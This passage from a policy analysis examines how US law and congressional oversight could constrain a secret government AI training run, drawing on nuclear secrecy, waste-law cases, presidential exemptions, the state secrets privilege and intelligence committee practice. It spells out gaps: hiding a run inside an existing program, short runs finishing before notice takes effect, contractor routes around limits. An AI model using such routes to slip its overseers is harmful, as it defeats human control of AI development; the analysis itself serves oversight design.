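The raid shows that ordinary law enforcement can get inside a secret plant. But it depended on evidence that investigators could find from outside, because contaminated water and smoke leave a site. A training run produces much less evidence that can be detected from outside. People outside the laboratory in the test case might notice its electricity use and cooling equipment, but they couldn't tell from either whether the computers were training a model or simulating a warhead.

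### The radiation experiments

Secrecy also hid what the nuclear program did to people. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate reports of unethical Cold War research. The committee found that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of them with very low doses of radioactive tracers, according to the publisher's description of its book, *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996). Some experiments were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb program injected 18 patients with plutonium, apparently without telling most of them what it was.

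The silence was only partly meant to protect military secrets. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the original secrecy and the government's later failure to be honest. The committee's inquiry came 20 years after the last experiments it counted, too late to protect anyone who took part.

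The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also studied deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. In the "Green Run" of December 1949, operators at the Hanford plant in Washington State released radioactive iodine to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. Modern environmental law generally requires the government to review such a release and tell the public beforehand. But the committee warned that secrecy could undermine those procedures and was not sure the law would prevent another Green Run.

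### Department of Energy v. Ohio

By the 1980s, the Clean Water Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main law on hazardous waste, explicitly required federal facilities to get permits and follow the same rules as everyone else. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee rejected the Energy Department's argument that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its Oak Ridge weapons plant from RCRA. After that, the main dispute was over what would happen to an agency that broke the rules.

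Ohio sued the Department of Energy in 1986 over a uranium processing plant at Fernald. The department admitted that the plant had contaminated soil, air and surface water and had exceeded the limits in its water permit. It accepted that it needed permits and that a court could order it to comply and fine it for disobeying. It denied only that a state could fine it for past violations.

In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the department. Both statutes authorize fines against a "person," but neither included the United States in its general definition of the term. The sections that let citizens sue polluters did list the United States as a person, but the Court decided that this only allowed people to sue it and did not make it liable for every penalty. The Clean Water Act also mentions federal liability for "civil penalties arising under Federal law."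 The justices could not determine what Congress had meant by this phrase and suggested that perhaps "someone was careless." They resolved doubts about the text in the government's favor because a waiver of immunity must be unequivocal.

Three justices disagreed in part and thought Congress had been clear enough. They also cited the record of self-regulation, under which federal facilities violated the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, and the Defense and Energy Departments' rate of compliance with RCRA was 10 to 15 percent lower than private industry's. The Energy Department expected to spend $40 billion to $70 billion over 20 years cleaning up or containing its contamination.

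The majority thought court orders backed by growing fines would be enough to make an agency comply in the future. Such orders could plausibly work against a plant that pollutes year after year, but they would work badly against a 116-day training run, because the model would probably exist before a court could issue one. A research limit therefore needs penalties for past violations even more than a pollution law does.

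### What Congress wrote in reply

Congress was already working on a bill to strengthen RCRA, and less than six months after the decision it passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The act addressed the Court's reasoning almost phrase by phrase. It added every federal department, agency and instrumentality to RCRA's definition of a person. It made agencies liable for civil and administrative fines "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature," and for one-time as well as continuing violations. Under the act, the United States also "hereby expressly waives any immunity" from these requirements. According to an explanation hosted by the EPA, the waiver covers more than the enforcement tools the act lists, but not violations before the act.

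A research limit that already names federal agencies could add a waiver modeled on this one:

> The United States expressly waives any immunity from orders, injunctions and civil penalties under this Act, whether they punish a past violation or compel future compliance.

The 1992 act also allows states that run their own hazardous waste programs to inspect federal sites. It requires the EPA to begin an administrative case against a federal agency whenever it would begin one against anyone else, although the agency may confer with the EPA's administrator before an order becomes final. State enforcement is especially useful because the Justice Department has long maintained that one executive agency cannot sue another, and a federal fine on a federal agency mostly moves money within the government.

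Officials and employees do not have to pay civil penalties for their official acts, but they can go to prison for crimes under the waste laws. The agencies cannot face criminal sanctions. For a secret program, the threat to individuals may matter more than the fines, because a laboratory director can treat a fine as a budget expense but would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

Congress made one large concession to the Energy Department, which lacked the capacity to treat all its waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The act gave the department three years before it could be fined for storing this waste. After that, the department could still avoid fines by following a treatment plan approved by the state or, in some cases, the EPA. A similar arrangement could give an AI laboratory time to install monitoring equipment, provided that someone outside the agency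 approved the plan.

The waiver changed only RCRA, the hazardous waste law, so the Supreme Court's decision still protects agencies from punitive fines under the Clean Water Act. RCRA also leaves purely radioactive material to the Atomic Energy Act, under which the Energy Department largely regulates itself, with advice from an independent safety board that Congress created in 1988. State inspectors can therefore control how a weapons plant handles its waste solvents, but not which weapons it designs. A limit on AI research would have to regulate a classified program's main work, which no environmental law did.

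### Groom Lake and the presidential exemption

RCRA has always let the president exempt a federal site from any of its requirements if that is "in the paramount interest of the United States." An exemption lasts up to one year, and the president can renew it by making a new determination. Every January the president must report the past year's exemptions to Congress, with the reasons for each. Lack of money can justify an exemption only if the president asked Congress for the money and Congress refused it.

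The best-known use of the clause came from a lawsuit over a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. Former workers said burning hazardous waste in the open had poisoned them. In 1994 they sued the Air Force for violating RCRA and the EPA for failing to inspect the base.

The case against the EPA had some success. After the workers sued, EPA staff with clearances inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste. The Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, told the court that cleared Nevada environmental officials had had access to the base since 1990. So outside inspectors, both state and federal, can work inside one of the most secret sites in the country.

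RCRA also requires the EPA to publish its inspection reports, and the trial judge found no exception in the law for classified ones. He gave the government until October 2, 1995 to release the data or get an exemption, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base*. President Clinton signed *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995) three days before the deadline. It exempted the base only from rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people, so the rules on handling waste still applied. In 1980, President Carter had exempted Fort Allen, in Puerto Rico, from all of RCRA.

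Clinton renewed the exemption in 1996 and 1997. George W. Bush did the same in September 2001 and reported it to Congress the following January, as the law requires, in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2002). A White House determination extended it again in September 2003. An annual deadline forces a president to take responsibility for an exemption, but does little to end one when the reason for secrecy stays the same.

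The case against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets the government withhold military secrets from a lawsuit. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally. If the court accepts that disclosure would endanger national security, the other side cannot overcome the privilege, however much it needs the information. Widnall claimed it for ten categories of information, including environmental data, because foreign spies could use soil, water or waste samples to work out what the base was doing. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit found that the subject of the lawsuit was a state secret and dismissed the workers' case. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal (RCFP, *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case*, 1998). *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online* (Aftergood,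 2006) reported that a researcher had since discovered some of the information in a safety manual the Air Force itself had published, which listed the hazardous products of burning aircraft wreckage.

The workers argued that Congress meant the presidential exemption to be the only way to keep RCRA information secret. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the exemption frees a site from a legal duty while the privilege only keeps evidence out of court. Judge Tashima agreed with the result but thought this part of the opinion was unnecessary and wrong. He pointed out that the privilege lets a department head withhold the same information without the president's approval, an annual renewal or a report to Congress.

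In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court made it harder for a statute to displace the state secrets privilege by implication. It held that a surveillance statute with its own procedure for secret evidence did not displace the privilege, partly because the statute never mentioned it. A limit on AI research would need to name the privilege and specify how judges should handle classified evidence, such as by reviewing it in a closed hearing.

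Exemptions can also cover activities that are not secret. In April 2026 Trump used the Clean Water Act's version of the clause to exempt Air Force jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada. According to the White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026), the exemption lasts until April 20, 2027 and leaves two sections of the act in force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026) gives the official reason, which was to remove obstacles to combat training. If an AI law used the same "paramount interest" standard, a president could give a similar reason for exempting an AI training run.

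### The commander-in-chief objection

A president might also claim the right to ignore a research limit. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have argued that Congress may not direct military operations. Supporters of a broad reading of this power would extend it to weapons research. They would argue that a president must be able to respond if an enemy is close to building a decisive AI system, and that Congress might be unable to change the law in time. They could add that the president controls access to secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the power to control national security information comes from the president's constitutional role and does not require a statute.

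The Constitution gives Congress the power to supply the armed forces. Article I empowers Congress to raise and support armies, maintain a navy, and make rules to govern and regulate both. No one may spend Treasury money without an appropriation, and Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The commander in chief directs the forces and weapons that Congress has provided. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and that Congress alone controls the money for military procurement.

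Congress has already limited research at the weapons laboratories. In 1993 it barred the energy secretary from conducting or commissioning research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. Congress repealed the ban, known as the Spratt-Furse amendment, in 2003 at the request of George W. Bush's administration, which wanted to study such weapons. The laboratories still needed specific approval from Congress to begin engineering development. This is better evidence than the environmental cases, because the law restricted what government weapons scientists could study. However, the ban was easier to accept than an AI limit might be, because the United States already had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

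The argument for Congress is therefore stronger on research. It is weaker once a system is in use in a war, because a ban on changing the model could look like an attempt to direct the fighting. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting training runs and their funding while leaving commanders to decide how to use existing systems.

But the objection can have an effect even if no court accepts it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that a 1978 surveillance law could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence on the enemy, and the government monitored communications without the warrants the law required. If government lawyers gave similar advice about a secret AI program, the people who might challenge the advice would not know about it. A funding ban would have the same weakness. The laboratory in the test case would also already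 own its computers, so the extra cost of a forbidden run could go unnoticed in an ordinary electricity bill.

### Reactor approvals move back to the Energy Department

Since 2025 the government has partly reversed the 1974 split. In an executive order of May 23, 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, Trump told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having them running by July 4, 2026. Private companies would build them. In its call for applications, the department promised that they would not need an NRC license, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025).

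Under the 1974 act, the NRC licenses reactors that demonstrate a design's suitability for commercial use. In the order, Trump avoided this requirement by finding that advanced test reactors that sell no power are for research instead. They therefore fall under the Energy Department's jurisdiction if the department has enough control over them. These can include reactors that companies build under contract with the department. NPR (2025) reported that the NRC only consults on the program.

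The department then rewrote its own safety rules. Because these were internal orders and not federal regulations, it did not have to publish a proposal or take public comments. It showed the new orders to the companies but not to the public. Brumfiel, who obtained copies, found that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They replaced over 500 pages of security directives with 23 pages and dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. They also replaced a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with advice to avoid them. Some experts think the old radiation principle had become too strict, and the department insists it has maintained safety. It made the orders public about a month after the story appeared, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

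The program was fast. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported that two reactors had started by late June 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) celebrated a fourth ahead of its July 4 goal. In November the department cleared another, in Texas, for unrestricted operation, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Supporters say this proves the old process was needlessly slow. A few months of operation cannot show whether the new rules are safe, because serious reactor accidents are rare even under poor rules.

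The NRC still licenses commercial power reactors. In October 2026 it finalized a rule that lets applicants use test data from Energy and War Department projects, but it will continue to evaluate each commercial project itself, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). A companion order from May 2025 requires the Army to start running a reactor under its own regulation at a US base by September 30, 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Mini-Nukes for Bases to Outpace Rivals*.

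The same route could open in AI if Congress limited companies but exempted government research. A company that could not legally train a model on its own could train it under contract with the Energy Department, which would call the project research and write the safety rules. The company would keep the experience it gained, and perhaps the rights to use the methods commercially. A clause covering agencies that pay others to train models would close this route if it had no exception for research.

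## What congressional committees are told about secret programs and what they can stop

Congress is the main body outside the executive branch that regularly learns about secret American programs. Several statutes require agencies to notify particular committees before such a program begins, and agencies may spend only the money that Congress provides. A committee cannot order a program to stop, but it can refuse money or write a restriction into the next annual bill, which both houses must pass and the president may veto.

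### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The broadest rule, 50 U.S.C. § 3091, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency is still planning. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities. However, the law explicitly does not require the committees to approve an activity before an agency starts it.

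The statute is less clear about the most sensitive secrets. Section 3091 gives agencies no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. But section 3092 requires agency heads to inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Administrations have relied on that phrase to brief a few leaders instead of a whole committee.

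An agency could also argue that training a general-purpose AI model is ordinary research, not an intelligence activity. That argument would not remove an intelligence agency's duty to notify Congress of a controlled access program, because the duty depends on how the agency protects the work, whatever the work is. Under section 3091a of the U.S. Code, an agency head may not set up such a program, or a compartment within one, before notifying the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders in Congress. The agency also may not spend national intelligence funds on a program created since December 23, 2024 until it has given that notice.

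The director of national intelligence must then brief the same people on every controlled access program at least twice a year, and sooner if a committee or one of the four leaders asks. Each agency sends a yearly list of its active and closed compartments. It must also give notice before moving a capability out of a program, except in an urgent counterintelligence case or when a reorganization requires it. So an agency would normally have to tell Congress before handing a newly trained model to a military special access program.

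Section 3091a does not set a waiting period. An agency could notify Congress on Monday and start training on Tuesday.

### Special access programs and waivers

A separate statute requires the Defense Department to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of a new special access program and then wait 30 days before starting it. Early each year it also sends them a report with a short description of each program, its milestones and its costs. Similar statutes cover the Energy Department's nuclear defense work, which includes the weapons laboratories, and special access programs at most civilian agencies.

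The secretary of defense can waive the requirement to include certain information in these reports if the secretary decides that including it would harm national security. The department then gives the information, and the reason for the waiver, only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, usually about eight people in total. They cannot discuss the program with their colleagues, and most of their staff cannot know about it. The Energy Department's statutes allow similar waivers.

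Defense and intelligence programs report to different committees, so members may see only part of a connected effort. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs impede its oversight of work in space. The defense committees had agreed to one-time briefings on some military programs, which the Intelligence Committee found valuable. If an intelligence agency paid for an AI model, a weapons laboratory trained it and the military used it, there could similarly be no committee that saw the whole project.

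### Who would learn of the test case

If a laboratory trains a successor model in secret, who in Congress is told depends mostly on which agency sponsors the project and how it classifies the work.

| How the sponsor organizes the project | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| New Defense Department special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | At least 30 days before it starts, then yearly |
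| New Energy Department special access program in nuclear defense work | Armed services and appropriations committees | At least 30 days before it starts, then yearly |
| New controlled access program of an intelligence agency | Intelligence and appropriations committees and four party leaders | Before it starts, with no minimum wait, then twice a year |
| Waived program | Chair and senior minority member of each defense committee | Around the time it starts, then as the department reports |
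| New work inside an existing program | Possibly no one in Congress | At the next report or briefing, if the project appears in it |

The last row shows the easiest way to avoid giving the committees notice. A laboratory that already runs a secret computing program could put its AI agents to work there without creating a new program. The yearly report might then describe the whole program as "advanced computing." The rule for controlled access programs is stricter here because it also requires notice of a new compartment, but an agency can still start a training run without creating one.

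Suppose instead that the Defense Department follows the ordinary procedure and gives notice on March 1. The laboratory may start on March 31, and a 116-day training run would end on July 25. The next fiscal year begins on October 1, and Congress usually passes the defense authorization act in December, so the model would exist months before a funding ban could take effect.

During the 30 days, committee members could hold a closed hearing, demand documents, issue a subpoena or warn the secretary that they would cut something else the department wants. Officials often take such warnings seriously because they need those members' votes every year. But the committee could not issue a binding order. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president, so a law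 that let one committee halt a training run would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A law could instead make the laboratory wait 180 days after notice, which would avoid this problem and give Congress time to pass a bill.

A member could also make the program public. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee meeting to read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But the House or Senate can discipline a member who does this, and the agencies would probably stop trusting the member's committee. Under the Senate's rules, the Intelligence Committee can also vote to release a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides whether to release it. The Senate has never publicly overridden a president this way.

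### Control through the budget

Congress controls secret programs through two kinds of annual law. An authorization act permits activities and usually sets limits on spending, and an appropriations act supplies the money. Intelligence agencies need both, because they may spend only on activities Congress has specifically authorized. Most of the amounts are secret, so the committees put them in a classified annex.

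The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 explains that the schedule of amounts in the classified annex has the status of law. The rest of the annex describes how the committees intend the money to be spent. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules. Congress could therefore use the annex to limit a particular secret AI project without revealing that the project exists.

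Agencies do not always obey even a public law. According to the same statement, Congress had ordered the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. They had not done so, and the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries." The committees set a new deadline of 30 days. Few officials had an obvious reason to resist such a modest order. An agency that believed it was in a race to build a decisive AI system would have a much stronger reason to delay.

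A training run would also be hard to find in the budget. The run in the test case would cost about $140 million, less than 0.2 percent of the $81.9 billion the administration requested for national intelligence in 2027. The defense appropriations bill is larger, at nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies together, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

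The committees can also object when an agency moves money from one purpose to another. By long practice, the Defense Department asks them before shifting larger sums mid-year. But when House committees refused a request in March 2019 to shift $1 billion to fencing on the Mexican border, the department moved the money anyway. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a proposed clause to ensure that agencies shift intelligence funds only through the procedure already in law.

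A funding ban on research can also have a secret exception. In 2003 Congress ended Total Information Awareness (later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness), a Pentagon research project on software that would search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The public text of the appropriations act forbade spending on the project but exempted certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in the classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the research had moved to an office at the NSA. Members who knew about the annex could consider this a sensible compromise, but the public believed that Congress had closed the project. A public ban on AI research could have a similar exception that few people would read.

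A committee may also be unable to stop a secret program that other committees support. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the Senate Intelligence Committee had tried two years in a row to cancel an expensive stealth satellite program, but that other committees had kept funding it. The director of national intelligence reportedly ended the program in 2007.

Even a clear ban from the whole Congress may not stop a secret program. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff then raised money for the Contras from foreign governments and secret arms sales to Iran, and hid the effort from Congress for about two years.

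### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which operated from 1946 to 1977 with nine members from each house, was the strongest committee Congress has ever set over a secret technology. The 1946 act that created it required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which was the first time Congress used that phrase.

Unlike most joint committees, which only study a subject, the joint committee could send bills to both the House and the Senate. It had almost sole control of atomic energy legislation, so an official who lost an argument there could not easily find a friendlier committee. It later gained the power to authorize all of the commission's spending. It also classified documents itself, hired technical staff and used the commission's experts. A committee with similar powers over AI could at least understand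 what the laboratory in the test case was doing.

This knowledge led to a valuable safety reform. In 1960 members of the joint committee visited American nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found that only a single American guard might be keeping foreign pilots from taking off with live bombs. The members pressed for a technical solution, and Agnew brought them an idea from Sandia for locks that would prevent anyone from arming a bomb without a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

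But the joint committee was also one of the nuclear program's strongest supporters. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Senator Brien McMahon, the joint committee's chair, and William Borden, its staff director, campaigned for the bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The committee later pushed for more weapons, nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, often faster than the executive branch wanted.

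Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 study *Government of the Atom* that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had come to help run the program it oversaw. Critics in the 1970s accused the committee of the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

The members had reasons to favor the program apart from secrecy. They believed the Soviet Union was dangerous, and many represented states with laboratories or plants. Members of a joint committee on AI would have similar reasons if they thought China was close behind. Spreading the work among committees with different interests reduces the risk that overseers will favor the program, but it also gives agencies more ways to avoid a skeptical committee.

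### The Church Committee

In the same years, Congress paid much less attention to intelligence than to nuclear weapons. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported informally to a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall told the Senate that the agency was willing to talk, but that he would rather not know some of its secrets.

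After the New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, the Senate set up the Church Committee, led by Senator Frank Church, to investigate. Over 16 months, the committee interviewed about 800 people and examined some 110,000 documents. It found that the CIA had plotted to assassinate foreign leaders and had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. It also found that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups.

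The inquiry is the best evidence that Congress can investigate secret agencies in depth. Its members came from both parties, the public was angry, and the White House released many records, though it resisted releasing others. The Senate created its permanent Intelligence Committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1978 law required warrants from a special court for many kinds of national security surveillance.

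But the Church Committee came very late, when the mail program had run for 20 years, the telegram program had run for almost 30, and both had ended or were ending. Newspaper reporting prompted the inquiry, since the members overseeing the agencies had not uncovered the abuses themselves. The committee's remaining records became eligible for public release in October 2026, after a review for secrets, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has asked the CIA to prioritize declassifying them.

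### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

The permanent intelligence committees had existed for 25 years when the NSA began its warrantless surveillance under President George W. Bush. The first congressional briefing, on October 25, 2001, was for four people, the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. The administration later briefed some other congressional leaders. Most committee members learned of the program from the New York Times in December 2005.

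The congressional leaders who knew about the program could do little. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing in July 2003. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or outside experts, so he could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. The briefing had also reminded him of Total Information Awareness. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure office and released it after the newspaper story.

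The administration's defenders point out that it told Congress about the program. Officials gave about 49 briefings by January 2007, and according to a later report by inspectors general, the former NSA director Michael Hayden recalled that no member had suggested stopping the program. Critics reply that members' silence means little when they hear only the agency's account, cannot seek advice and are not allowed to tell colleagues. Both arguments have some merit, since Rockefeller could have objected more strongly but had no good way to find out whether his worries were justified.

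After the program became public, members of Congress held hearings, and courts considered whether it was legal. Disclosure also let all of Congress vote on the surveillance, and laws passed in 2007 and 2008 allowed much of it to continue under new rules.

A briefing on automated AI research would probably be harder to follow than one on phone calls. A leader told that agents had "improved training efficiency" would need help to understand that the agents were designing a more capable successor. If the program were waived, that leader would face the same restrictions Rockefeller did.

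### The Senate's inquiry into CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of secret CIA prisons was its most thorough investigation of a single program. The CIA first told committee leaders about its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, on a prisoner. It did not brief the rest of the committee until September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush described the program in a speech.

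The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation program, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and produced a report of more than 6,700 pages. The committee approved the report in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The full report is still classified.

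The report identified 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of them. It concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence or cooperation. It also found that the CIA had given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about those methods and had impeded the committee's oversight.

The CIA admitted serious mistakes in managing the program but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and argued that the interrogations had produced useful information. Republicans on the committee, who had withdrawn from the study in 2009, objected that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The staff had relied on documents and earlier interview transcripts, partly because a criminal investigation made officials unwilling to talk. The lack of new interviews weakens the study as evidence of what officials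 intended, but the records are good evidence of what officials told Congress at the time.

The committee's staff worked in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA had supplied. In 2010 the agency removed about 900 documents or pages that the staff had already been able to read. Agency employees later searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The agency's inspector general found in July 2014 that five employees had gained access improperly, and the director, John Brennan, apologized. A CIA lawyer had already asked the Justice Department to investigate the committee's staff. The department declined to open a criminal case against either side.

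The study came too late to stop the program, because President Obama had already closed the secret prisons in January 2009, but it helped persuade Congress to pass a 2015 law that generally limits interrogators to methods in a published Army manual. For AI research, the dispute over computers may matter more than the final report. Almost all the evidence about the test case would be files on the laboratory's own cluster, where officials could delete, alter or withhold them. A law could require the laboratory to save experiment records as the agents produce them and send copies to a secure system that Congress controls.

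### Leaks, expertise and advice

Officials usually defend narrow briefings by pointing to the risk of leaks, and Congress has had some. In 1976 the House voted not to publish the secret report of its investigation into the intelligence agencies, but someone gave a copy to the journalist Daniel Schorr. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after showing a reporter an unreleased draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 the committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about contacts with reporters.

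Supporters of wider briefings reply that the most damaging losses of secrets have come from inside the agencies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI spied for Moscow for years, and the NSA contractor Edward Snowden copied a huge number of files. The comparison is imperfect because the agencies have far more people with clearances than Congress does. But these cases weaken the claim that withholding information about a program from Congress keeps it secret.

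The risk also depends on what the committee needs to see. To check a computing cap, members would need to know the size of a training run, its purpose and who approved it. They would not need the model's weights or most of its code. Checking a ban on automated research would be riskier, because someone would have to look at what the AI agents had discovered, and a valuable training method might be short enough to describe in a paragraph.

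A better objection is that the committees are short of technical knowledge. Each intelligence committee has a few dozen staff to cover all the intelligence agencies, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific questions for members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, now has a science and technology team, but intelligence agencies have long resisted giving its auditors full access. The Senate Intelligence Committee still uses the Government Accountability Office, and in August 2026 asked it to audit intelligence support for visa checks.

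Congress has used outside experts with security clearances before. In the late 1990s, the Senate Intelligence Committee set up an advisory group of cleared scientists and executives, which warned that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications technology. The committee's 2026 report recommends giving leading AI researchers and companies faster clearances or one-time access to classified information. This is meant to help them deal with foreign spies, but the same access could let independent researchers advise the committee on a secret training run.

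Outside advisers can lose secrets as well. In January 1953 a secret document on the history of the hydrogen bomb disappeared while the physicist John Wheeler was taking it to Washington by train. The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked him to review it, and the FBI never found it. A committee can reduce this risk by making advisers read such documents in a secure room. This is inconvenient, but much better than having senators evaluate training runs without outside advice.

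### AI provisions in the 2026 acts

The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which includes the year's intelligence authorization act, became law on December 18, 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act. The most important ones deal with how the Defense Department should assess, secure and adopt AI, and do not limit how powerful a model it may train.

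Section 1533 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, using a common framework. But a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and the definition excludes any system "used solely for research, development, testing, or evaluation" that the department has not put into operation, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The model in the test case would be excluded on both grounds. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems may include the most powerful and the hardest to monitor, and they urge Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

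Section 1535 comes closer to addressing automated research. It requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare policies for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must forecast how such systems might develop and consider how people could override them. It must report to the armed services and appropriations committees by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The department must publish the unclassified part of the report and may add a classified annex.

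The law gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026 to create the committee. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that it had done so, though the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing in March. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, so its report may depend heavily on whether its two chairs take an interest. The report would only inform Congress, because this section of the law does not restrict any research.

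Section 1061, which concerns autonomous weapons, is the provision that most clearly applies before a system is finished. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Section 1061 now requires the department to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of each waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted and how long it is expected to last. Congress could require similar notice of exceptions to a limit on AI research, although a short training run could be well under way before the notice arrived.

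The intelligence act requires each agency to track and evaluate the AI it buys or develops, including its safety and lawfulness (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). This duty could cover a model that an intelligence agency trained for itself, but the section does not require agencies to send the results to Congress. It also directs agencies to share useful models and weights with one another where practical, which could help a successor model spread beyond the program that made it. The intelligence committees' joint statement adds that agencies should keep testing their systems and set conditions for retraining or retiring them.

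### The bills for 2027

By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version of the 2027 defense act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Both versions deal with autonomous weapons, and Basumallik and colleagues found the Senate committee's draft much more detailed. The drafts also include rules on reporting AI incidents and using AI agents at scale. These provisions mainly concern systems the military uses or plans to use.

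The most promising text is Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would require the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days on each "novel use" of AI that an agency is considering for the following year, including the risks, the computing needed and the tests still to be done. The committees could therefore learn about a project before it starts.

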